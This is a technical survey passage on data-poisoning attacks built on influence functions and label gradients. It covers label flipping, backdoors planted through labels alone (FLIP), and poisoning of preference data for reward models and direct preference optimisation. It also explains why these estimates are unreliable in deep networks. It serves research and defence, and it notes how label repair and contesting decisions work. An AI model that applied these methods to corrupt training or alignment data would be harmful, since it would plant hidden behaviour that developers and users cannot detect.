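Other researchers had an early chance to optimise something closer to a label in recommender systems. In a common design, the system learns a vector x for each user and a vector y for each item, and predicts the user's rating of the item as xᵀy. The known ratings are the labels. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), Fang, Gong and Liu add fake users who give a chosen item the highest rating, and optimise which other items these users rate.

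Ratings are whole numbers, so Fang and colleagues first let them vary continuously. They then differentiate the learner's zero-gradient conditions to find how an item's vector y responds to the fake user's rating w:

∂y/∂w = (λI + Σ xxᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z

The sum runs over the real users who rated the item, z is the fake user's vector, and λ is the strength of the regularisation. The inverse plays the same role as the inverse Hessian, but the matrix is only 64 by 64, so it is easy to invert. The formula holds the users' vectors fixed, although retraining would change them too. Mei and Zhu's attack on the support vector machine uses a similar shortcut when it holds the multipliers fixed. The attack here uses the optimised ratings only to select 20 items for each fake user. It then draws the actual ratings at random around each item's average, to make the fake users look normal.

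Fang and colleagues use influence functions for a separate purpose, to find the 400 real users with the most influence on the predictions for the promoted item. They then optimise the attack for those users alone. On data from the review site Yelp, they added about 58 fake users, or 0.5% of the number of real ones. The share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the promoted item rose from 0.15% to 22.6%. The share was still 4.7% after a detector trained on examples of the attack had removed the accounts it flagged.

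Little of this success came from the influence functions. Optimising for all users instead of the selected 400 gave 23.0% in the same test, and selection helped slightly in the other nine combinations of dataset and attack size. Choosing 400 users at random gave 16.5%, so influence functions mainly let the attacker optimise for far fewer users with almost the same success. Later papers used them more directly. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) used them to alter the histories of existing users, and *Infusion* (2026) used them to edit documents in a language model's training data.

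## Choosing which labels to flip

A class label cannot change by a small amount, so Mei and Zhu left attacks on class labels for future work. An attacker who may flip K labels must choose K examples and a new class for each. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to flip 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, and 1,000 flips later proved enough to plant a backdoor.

### Relaxing, ranking and searching

The attacker can treat the labels as continuous. If the two classes are coded as −1 and +1, a relaxed label may take any value in between. The attacker follows the implicit gradient until A stops falling, then flips the K labels that have moved furthest and restores the rest.

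Ranking the labels is quicker. The attacker computes dA/dyᵢ for every label once, on the clean data, and multiplies it by the change in yᵢ that a full flip would make. The attacker then flips the K labels with the largest predicted reduction in A. However, each prediction assumes that every other label stays unchanged.

A greedy search avoids that assumption by flipping one label at a time and retraining in between. If the attacker tested every candidate by retraining, choosing 1,000 flips on CIFAR-10 would take about 46 years, even with Jordan's fast training method. Picking each flip with the implicit gradient cuts this to 1,000 training runs and 1,000 solves.

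All these methods can fail on a fit with only three examples. Suppose the inputs are 3, 4 and 5, every label is −1, and the learner fits a line through the origin by least squares. The slope is then

θ̂ = (3y₁ + 4y₂ + 5y₃)/50 = −0.24

The attacker wants a slope of 0.04 and may flip two labels. Flipping a label changes it by 2, so the three possible flips raise the slope by 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20.

With relaxed labels, following the gradient reaches the target slope of 0.04 exactly, with the labels ending at −0.16, 0.12 and 0.40. Rounding then flips the second and third labels, which have moved furthest, and the slope overshoots to 0.12. Ranking picks the same pair. A greedy search first flips the label at 5, which brings the slope closest to the target, and then the label at 3, the best remaining choice.

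| Method | Inputs whose labels flip | Slope | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | −0.24 | 0.28 |
| Ranking, or relaxing and rounding | 4 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Greedy search with retraining | 5 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best pair | 3 and 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

The attacker must find numbers among 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 that add up to 0.28. This is the subset-sum problem, which is easy for three numbers but NP-hard in general. In this fit, the flips interact only through the attacker's objective, because θ̂ is linear in the labels. In a logistic regression or a neural network, each flip also changes the Hessian and therefore the effect of the next flip.

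### Early attacks and a guarantee

Label flipping is older than Mei and Zhu's bilevel formulation. In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published an attack that flips labels to raise a support vector machine's overall loss. Mei and Zhu count it among the heuristic methods that their framework was meant to replace. In 2017, Zhao and others published a label-contamination attack that treats the victim's model as a black box. According to *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, the attacker still has to set a limit on the number of flips and supply an objective model.

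Mei and Zhu took up label flipping soon after their main paper, in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015). A function of a set is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set within it. Greedy methods have proven guarantees for such functions.

To obtain a submodular problem, they choose a target model h* and score each flip by how much it lowers the loss of h* on that example:

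gᵢ = φ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)) − φ(−yᵢ, h*(xᵢ))

Here φ is the learner's loss. For logistic loss the gain simplifies to −yᵢh*(xᵢ), so the most valuable labels to flip are those that disagree most strongly with the target model's predictions. Each flip uses part of a budget, and the attacker maximises the total gain within that budget. Because the gains are additive, this is the knapsack problem.

Mei and Zhu's greedy rule repeatedly takes the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost, and they cite a guarantee of at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible total. The rule alone doesn't always reach that level. Suppose the budget is 10, one flip gains 2 at a cost of 1, and another gains 10 at a cost of 10. The rule takes the first flip, has too little budget left for the second, and ends with 20% of the best total. The guarantee does hold if the attacker uses the better of the greedy result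 and the best single flip.

A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the total gain, not the trained model. The gains measure how well the new labels suit h*, but training on those labels may produce a different model. Mei and Zhu acknowledge in a footnote that their objective is "merely an encouragement toward h∗". In the three-example fit, with half the squared error as the loss, flipping a label gains 0.08 times that example's input. The method therefore flips the labels at inputs 4 and 5, which maximises the total gain exactly but still misses the target slope. If the attacker were allowed a third flip, the method would make that one too, and the slope would become 0.24.

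The method worked better on real data. Mei and Zhu attacked logistic regression and a support vector machine trained on 699 breast-cancer samples with nine features. The attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one feature's weight and keep the others unchanged. Each flip had a random cost between 1 and 10, and the total budget was 700. The method moved the chosen weight towards its target much faster than random flips did. The other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2.

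### A backdoor from labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, used relaxation and rounding to plant backdoors in neural networks without altering a single image. They start from a bilevel problem over the labels, but their attack, FLIP, does not use the implicit gradient. Its gradient is trajectory-based:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on data with an ordinary backdoor, such as extra pictures of trucks that carry a trigger and the label "deer", and saves the parameters along the way.
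2. From a saved point θₖ, the attacker takes one training step on a backdoored batch, which leads to θₖ₊₁. A second step from the same point uses clean images with adjustable soft labels and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to reduce ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², then repeats this from other saved points.
3. The attacker scores each image by how far the soft label's strongest wrong class exceeds the true class, and flips the images with the highest scores.

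The attacker computes each label update by differentiating through a single training step. The cross-entropy gradient is linear in the label, so in the second stage the attacker looks for labels that make the gradients of clean images add up to the gradient of the backdoored batch.

With a ResNet-32, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered truck images that the victim's model called deer was:

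| Labels flipped | Faint wave over the image | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave trigger, 1,000 flips lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack succeeded less often on a VGG-19 network, where 1,000 flips worked 48% of the time, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where even 1,500 flips worked only 57% of the time.

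The choice of images matters, because planting the backdoor took roughly ten times as many flips when the trucks relabelled as deer were chosen at random. Choosing the images that most resembled the trigger, pixel by pixel, was no better than choosing at random. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact network, since 1,500 labels chosen for a ResNet-32 gave 98% success on a ResNet-18.

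Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran the attack with 1,500 flips. They confirmed the result for the wave trigger, with 99.7% success, but the patch trigger reached only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. The patch triggers may have differed. Jha and colleagues describe a three-by-three patch at each corner, while Dey and Islam's trigger changes nine pixels, the size of a single patch.

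FLIP may relabel any image as any class, but Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of its 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". For a backdoor that makes a model classify dogs as cats, 1,499 of the new labels were "cat".

Rounding is unnecessary if the victim accepts soft labels, as in knowledge distillation. When Jha and colleagues trained a student model on the outputs of an ordinary backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time, because none of the student's training images contained the trigger. Soft labels optimised by FLIP did transfer the backdoor, and gave a better trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy than hard flips.

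### New flips at every training step

FLIP's attacker chooses the labels once, before the victim starts training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the model's parameters during training and chooses new flips in every round. The setting is distributed learning, where many workers contribute to each update and one of them is malicious. The attacker aims to lower the model's overall accuracy.

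The attack uses a one-step gradient. At each round, the attacker chooses labels that minimise the inner product ⟨Δ, g⟩ between a reference direction Δ and the poisoned training gradient g, so that g points as far as possible from Δ. For an indiscriminate attack, Δ is the gradient that the clean labels would have given. In multi-class logistic regression, each example's label contributes separately to ⟨Δ, g⟩, so the attacker can find the best new class for every example and flip the labels that reduce the inner product most. This ranking is exactly optimal for a single step because the flips do not interact within it. They do interact over many steps, and the proof does not cover the final model.

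El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a two-layer network. The attack generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and it did measurable damage when the attacker changed 5% of the labels. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker did more harm by choosing them from a large pool of examples than by flipping most of a small pool.

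The comparison in the title is with Little is Enough, an attack in which malicious workers send fabricated gradients. Label flips did nearly as much damage when the server combined the workers' gradients with a median or a trimmed mean. The comparison matches the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious workers. This favours the label attacker, who may choose those flips from a larger share of the data. A budget of 5% is also more generous here than in FLIP, because the attacker can flip different examples in every round.

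### Flipping preferences

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. An annotator sees two responses and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give preferred responses higher scores. The label records only which response the annotator picked, so a dishonest annotator can easily flip it, and a reviewer would struggle to prove that an unusual preference is false.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, use Mei and Zhu's implicit gradient almost unchanged. The attacker wants the reward model to score a chosen outcome above the others. They relax each flip to a number between −1 and 1 and compute the implicit gradient with the inverse Hessian. They average the gradient over several randomly initialised networks, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights. They then flip the comparisons with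 the largest values.

This worked best on small problems. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with 10% of the comparisons flipped. With larger inputs, the Hessian became the bottleneck. Solving for the gradient with conjugate gradients took about 12 hours per attack on Atari game images and about 5 hours on product reviews. Compressing the inputs to 20 numbers made the attack practical again, though with some loss of accuracy.

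Wu and colleagues also tried a heuristic that needs no gradient through training. To promote a response, the attacker flips comparisons in which a similar response lost. On the product reviews, the heuristic beat the gradient attack against a neural reward model, with 100% success at a budget of 5%. The gradient attack did slightly better against a linear reward model.

For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, Wu and colleagues used only the heuristic, because the gradient method did not scale. Flipping roughly 90 of about 30,000 labels (0.3%) gave 100% success in the only run they had the resources for. The attack was easy on this dataset because many of the comparisons contain identical responses, and the attacker could flip nearly every comparison relevant to the target. When they trained a language model using a reward model with 5% of its labels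 flipped, the language model chose the attacker's response 99% of the time, up from less than 1%.

An earlier attack, in *RLHFPoison* (2023), also ranks comparisons without differentiating through training. It aims to make a language model write longer answers. The attacker keeps comparisons in which a flip would favour the longer response, discards those whose flip would most change the clean reward model's loss, and, of the rest, flips those whose two responses differ most.

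### Preference flips as vectors that must add up

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse a simplified version in which each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let dᵢ be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the other, and let β be a constant of the training method. Flipping comparison i adds the vector βdᵢ to the training gradient, whatever the parameters are.

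That removes the inner problem. For training to end at chosen parameters θ*, the gradient must be zero there after the flips. If g* is the gradient at θ* with the clean labels, the attacker needs a set of flips F with

Σ βdᵢ = −g*, summed over the flips i in F

This problem is the three-example puzzle in many dimensions, and it is also NP-hard. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no βdᵢ is longer than 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g*‖/(2β) flips.

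Their greedy method picks the vector best aligned with what remains of −g*, subtracts it and repeats. Suppose all the vectors have the same length and some K flips reach the target exactly. The method is then guaranteed to find those flips if the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors is below 1/(2K − 1). In the three-example fit, all the vectors lie on one line, so that cosine is 1 and the guarantee does not apply. In a test with 200 random vectors in 200 dimensions, the largest cosine was 0.197, which guarantees success for up to three flips. In practice, the method still found most of the right flips when K was well above three.

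Yang and colleagues also used real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They flipped 7 of 50 comparisons, took the resulting parameters as the target, and recovered the same seven flips in about 0.14 milliseconds. Because they built the target from seven flips, the test shows that the search works, but not that a few flips could reach a target an attacker would want. For a full language model, the effect of a flip on the gradient generally depends on the parameters, so the attacker cannot treat the vectors as fixed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the minimum cost of steering a reward model to a chosen target.

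### Correcting labels with the same calculation

A developer can use the label gradient to repair a dataset. The developer sets A to the average loss on a small set of trusted examples, then changes the labels for which the gradient predicts the largest improvement. To reduce bias, the developer can instead set A to the gap between a model's average scores for two groups of people.

Suppose that in the three-example fit the label at 5 is +1 and the other two are −1, so the slope is −0.04. A trusted example has input 3 and label −1, but the model predicts −0.12. The derivative of the trusted loss with respect to the slope is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64, and with respect to each label it is 2.64xᵢ/50. All three derivatives are positive, so lowering any label would reduce the trusted loss, but only the label at 5 is not already −1. Flipping it to −1 changes the prediction to −0.72 and reduces the trusted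 loss from 0.39 to 0.04.

The calculation does not show whether the label at 5 was wrong. If inputs near 5 belong to the positive class and the trusted set contains none of them, the developer gets the same recommendation and erases a correct label. Rare but legitimate cases are especially at risk. Having a person check the suggested labels, as Koh and Liang proposed for emails, is safer than relabelling automatically.

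People affected by a model could use a similar search to contest its decisions. If flipping a small set of training labels would reverse a decision, the person can check whether any of those labels are wrong. In 2023, Yang, Xu and Yu proposed using influence functions to find such sets. According to *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, their method requires knowledge of the model and its loss, and the sets it finds may be larger than necessary.

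That paper's own tool assumes only that the classifier is linear. In one collection of handwritten digits, it found a 0 that could be classified as a 4 if an attacker changed two of the thousands of training labels. This is the best case for the attacker, because it requires only that some linear classifier fit the changed labels and classify the digit as a 4, and training might well produce a different classifier.

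## Why the implicit gradient is unreliable in deep networks

The implicit gradient has worked best on models with few parameters and a ridge penalty, trained until the training gradient is almost zero. Deep networks rarely meet these conditions. Many settings of their parameters fit the training data equally well, the Hessian often has no inverse, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. An attacker can still compute an implicit gradient for every label, but the implicit function theorem no longer guarantees that it predicts the effect of retraining.

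### Flat directions and damping

Take a model with two parameters, θ₁u + θ₂v, and fit it by least squares to two examples. The first has features u = 1 and v = 0. The second has u = 0 and v = s, where s is small, so θ₂ affects only the second example, and only slightly. The Hessian has a curvature of 1/2 along θ₁ and s²/2 along θ₂, and the derivative formula gives

dθ₂/dy₂ = (s/2)/(s²/2) = 1/s

Raising the second label by one unit changes θ₂ by 10 when s is 0.1 and by 100 when s is 0.01, because θ₂ must change that much to fit the new label. The prediction at a test input with u = 0 and v = 1 changes by the same amount.

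Damping changes the formula to (s/2)/(s²/2 + λ). For s = 0.01, the estimate depends almost entirely on λ:

| Damping λ | Estimated dθ₂/dy₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |

If the learner trains all the way to the new minimum, θ₂ moves by 100. If it continues from its old parameters and takes only 1,000 gradient steps of size 1, θ₂ moves by 4.9, close to the estimate with λ = 0.001. By choosing λ, the attacker is in effect guessing how long the learner will train.

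If s is exactly zero, no training example constrains θ₂, and the Hessian is singular. Gradient descent leaves θ₂ at its random starting value, so a new seed changes the test prediction even if no label changes. The damped formula gives a derivative of zero, which is correct for a learner that continues from its old parameters but misses the effect of a new seed.

When curvature is negative, a small change in damping can reverse the sign of the estimated gradient. If the curvature in one direction is −0.005, damping of 0.004 changes it to −0.001, whose inverse is −1,000, while damping of 0.006 changes it to 0.001, whose inverse is +1,000. If this direction dominates the gradient, the attacker would move the label opposite ways under the two settings.

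### Unfinished training, random seeds and large changes

As Koh and Liang argued, stopping training before it converges need not distort comparisons between examples. But it does distort predictions about the retrained model, because the derivative leaves out how the extra training changes the parameters.

The order of the training examples also matters. *f-INE* (2025) compared influence scores between training runs that used the same data in different orders. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late. Influence functions and two other popular methods, TRAK and TracIn, were all inconsistent in this way. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's seed can at best aim for a good result on average, as Wu and colleagues did. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes predicting how a dataset affects the distribution of possible outcomes. Some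 training examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

The implicit gradient treats the rest of the dataset as fixed when one example changes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that in a system that keeps learning, changing one example can change which data the learner receives later. This could happen with a spam filter whose users correct its mistakes.

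An attacker who flips 1,000 labels moves the parameters much too far for a derivative to predict the change reliably. Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that adding up the estimated effects of removing each example in a related group tends to understate the effect of removing the whole group, although the totals still rank groups well. Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact gradients through standard training are often infinite and generally unhelpful.

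### Tests on deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. They first trained a network on the Iris flower dataset that was small enough for them to compute its exact Hessian. With weight decay, a ridge penalty on the parameters, the estimated ranking of the most influential sixth of the training examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from retraining. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and with damping of 0.001 the correlation was only 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

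On these networks, the sampled series that Koh and Liang used was only slightly less accurate than the exact Hessian, so most of the error came from the first-order formula rather than the solver.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations with retraining, all with weight decay:

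| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Correlations were usually lower for a test image with a typical loss. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.09. Weight decay did not reliably raise correlations. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and two VGG networks had higher correlations without it, with ResNet-18 reaching 0.69.

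For the small convolutional network, the estimates were accurate only for the most influential training images. Images at the 30th percentile of influence had much lower correlations. This inaccuracy matters less to an attacker, who is looking for the most influential examples.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable benchmark there. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes over the unchanged data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Random drift of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to these experiments to examine the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions.

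### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence estimates accurately predict something other than retraining. They divide the difference between an estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. The estimate describes training that continues from the old parameters, while a learner that retrains starts from random ones.
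2. The proximity gap. Damping keeps the parameters near their old values.
3. The non-convergence gap. Further training also fits the unchanged data better, which the estimate leaves out.
4. The linearisation error. The estimate follows a tangent instead of the true curve.
5. The solver error. The inverse-Hessian-vector product is approximate.

They measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, all five parts were zero to three decimal places. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the first three were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while linearisation and solver error were only 0.001 and 0.002, so a better solver would hardly have brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. For a small transformer language model, the first three were 58, 31 and 62, and the last two were no longer negligible, at 5.0 and 3.3.

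To define what the estimates do predict, Bae and colleagues replace the training objective with one that the trained parameters θˢ already minimise, whether or not training had converged. For squared error, and an attacker who changes one label and so turns example z into z′, the new parameters minimise

(1/2n) Σⱼ [f(xⱼ, θ) − f(xⱼ, θˢ)]² + (1/n)[L(z′, θ) − L(z, θ)] + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions by treating its original predictions as the training labels. The second introduces the poison, and the third is the damping term. Bae and colleagues study removing an example, where the second term is −L(z, θ)/n. For losses other than squared error, they replace the squared difference with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. They therefore call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

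The derivative of this response is the usual formula with H replaced by G + λI, where

G = (1/n) Σⱼ JⱼᵀCⱼJⱼ

Here Jⱼ is the derivative of the model's outputs on example j with respect to the parameters, and Cⱼ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network. For squared error and cross-entropy, G never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this response, not an approximation to the classical one.

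Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen MNIST images, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
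| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with retraining is much worse than Basu and colleagues found, probably in part because a randomly chosen image has so little effect that noise dominates the comparison. A further experiment by Bae and colleagues supports this explanation. They continued training twice, once with the image and once without it, and the correlation on MNIST rose from 0.21 to 0.73 when they used the difference between the two runs. The estimates contain information about the effect of the data, but other changes during training can obscure it.

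Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses for which the proximal response can replace retraining. They tested a different use, detecting mislabelled digits, and found over 80% of the wrong labels by inspecting 20% of the images. Poisoning is more demanding because the attack has to work on the model the victim trains. If the victim starts from scratch, the first three gaps are errors for the attacker, although Bae and colleagues regard them as differences between two legitimate questions. The estimates suit an attacker better if the victim briefly fine-tunes a model the attacker already has.

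The agreement with the proximal response also weakens when attacks are large. The linearisation error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the training set. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the response to whole groups of examples and compares its linear estimates with the full nonlinear version.

### EK-FAC

For a language model with billions of parameters, even G is far too large to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters using a factored approximation called EK-FAC.

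The approximation works one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs a by a matrix of weights, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is the outer product of a with d, the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. An older method, K-FAC, ignores the curvature between layers and treats a and d as statistically independent. The layer's block of G then becomes

G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ddᵀ

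The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the method only needs to invert two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of G has a trillion entries, but A and S have only a million entries each. To compute d, the method samples labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the training labels.

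K-FAC's assumption that a and d are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, with a = 1 and d = 3 for one example and a = 3 and d = 1 for another. The true curvature is the average of a²d², which is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of d² and gets 5 × 5 = 25, so without damping it underestimates the movement of the weight by a factor of 2.8. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S as its directions but measures the average squared gradient along each direction directly, which gives 9 here. It then adds λ to each average and inverts the result.

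The attacker has to fit A, S and the corrected values only once per model. Each new objective then needs a few matrix multiplications, whereas with the sampled series the attacker must recompute the whole series each time. On several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as the sampled series did. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature.

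These tests did not include retraining, which would have taken too much compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* leaves open how well the proximal response captures training, and predicts that this response will miss large reorganisations of a network. The method also holds the attention layers fixed. EK-FAC made it feasible to compute slopes for large models, and later attacks on language-model data use it, but it does not narrow any of the first three gaps that Bae and colleagues identified.

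More accurate curvature estimates still help. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that closer approximations to the Hessian improve influence scores. Geertsema and Geertsema's label gradient likewise lost accuracy when they approximated the Hessian.

### Tests on language models

An early study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. According to Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, the tasks that influence functions did poorly on included identifying harmful training data and backdoors, but those tests used the default method of averaging scores over all layers.

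Vitel and Chhabra added noise to the training data of models with up to seven billion parameters, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than scores from the first layers. Combining scores across layers by rank or vote often worked better than averaging them, so some of the earlier failures may have come from how the scores were combined.

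In a more controlled test, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained on the full data had learned it, they checked whether influence functions could identify the sentences responsible. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on an incorrect one. An attacker could do the same, since they know both the current answer and the desired one.

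For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The best figures were 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest method. However, a simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

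Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The rankings therefore contain useful information, but Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed and did not measure how much each sentence contributed or the effect of altering it.

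*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses no parameter gradients. It learns small adjustments to a frozen model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, then works out which examples account for those effects. On language models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, it scored higher than the strongest gradient-based methods on a standard test of predicting how a model responds to changes in its training set, and was more than 12 times as fast. However, it scores whole examples, so it could help an attacker decide which ones to copy or remove but not how to change a label.

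### How accurate an attack needs to be

Someone auditing a model's answer must identify the document that caused it, whereas an attacker only needs changes that work and can check them by training a surrogate model on the poisoned data. The evidence for the implicit gradient is most favourable when it is used for ranking. Estimates that have a correlation of 0.4 with the results of retraining would be poor for an audit, but they could still help an attacker choose which of 50,000 labels to try first.

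An attacker who makes many changes can also tolerate errors in their estimated directions. Suppose 1,000 soft labels have slopes of the same size and the estimate gets 60% of the signs right. If the attacker moves every label by the same small amount in its estimated direction, 600 changes help and 400 hurt, so the attack achieves 20% of what it would with perfect signs. An attacker who can change only one label has a 40% chance of moving it the wrong way. But changing more labels does not help if the estimates share a bias, for example because heavy damping suppresses the directions that matter.

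Few studies have tested the direction of label gradients in deep networks. Geertsema and Geertsema tested them successfully, but only on small networks in favourable conditions. Studies of deeper networks have mostly removed whole examples, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of changing a label.

Estimates of size are the least reliable. In the two-parameter example, changing only the damping changed the answer from 100 to 0.5. On Iris without weight decay, Basu and colleagues found that the estimated parameter changes differed substantially in size from the actual changes after retraining. An attacker therefore cannot rely on the slopes to decide how many labels to flip, and a defender cannot treat a small slope as proof that a label is harmless.

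## Differentiating through the training run, in whole or in part

When training stops short of a minimum, an attacker can differentiate through the learner's training steps instead of using the implicit gradient. This approach, called unrolling, treats training as one long computation and applies the chain rule to it. It needs neither an inverse Hessian nor convergence, but it can take a lot of memory, so most attacks on neural networks have differentiated through only part of the training run.

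### Training as a chain of updates

Suppose the learner starts at θ₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇_θ L(zⱼ, θₜ)

A label yᵢ enters every gₜ, so it pushes the parameters T times, and each push affects all the later steps. To add up these effects, the attacker works backwards. Let aₜ be the derivative of A with respect to the parameters at step t. At the end of training it is ∇A(θ_T), and each earlier value follows from the next one:

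aₜ = (I − ηHₜ) aₜ₊₁

The Hessian at step t, Hₜ, appears because moving the parameters also changes the gradient that the learner computes there. The slope for the label is then

dA/dyᵢ = −(η/n) Σₜ aₜ₊₁ᵀ ∂_y∇_θ L(zᵢ, θₜ), summed over t = 0 to T − 1

One backward pass gives the slopes for every label, as a single solve does with the implicit gradient. But the pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Ordinary automatic differentiation records every intermediate result, which would take terabytes even for a network trained on MNIST, according to Engstrom and colleagues. The attacker can save memory by storing only the optimiser's state after each step and recomputing the rest.

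A saved state takes 16 megabytes for a network with two million parameters trained with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Saving the state at every step of a 3,000-step run takes 48 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A two-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter, needs 24 gigabytes per state and 72 terabytes for a run of the same length.

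### From many steps to one

For a quadratic loss, unrolling enough steps recovers the implicit gradient. In the ridge regression with inputs 1, 2 and 3, the Hessian is 5 and the derivative of the fitted slope with respect to the third label is 0.2. If the attacker unrolls gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, each step halves the current derivative and adds 0.1, so the derivative goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and approaches 0.2.

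The table compares this with a much flatter loss, whose curvature is 0.05 and whose label pushes the parameter equally hard:

| Steps unrolled | Derivative, curvature 5 | Derivative, curvature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 19.9 |
| Implicit gradient | 0.20 | 20 |

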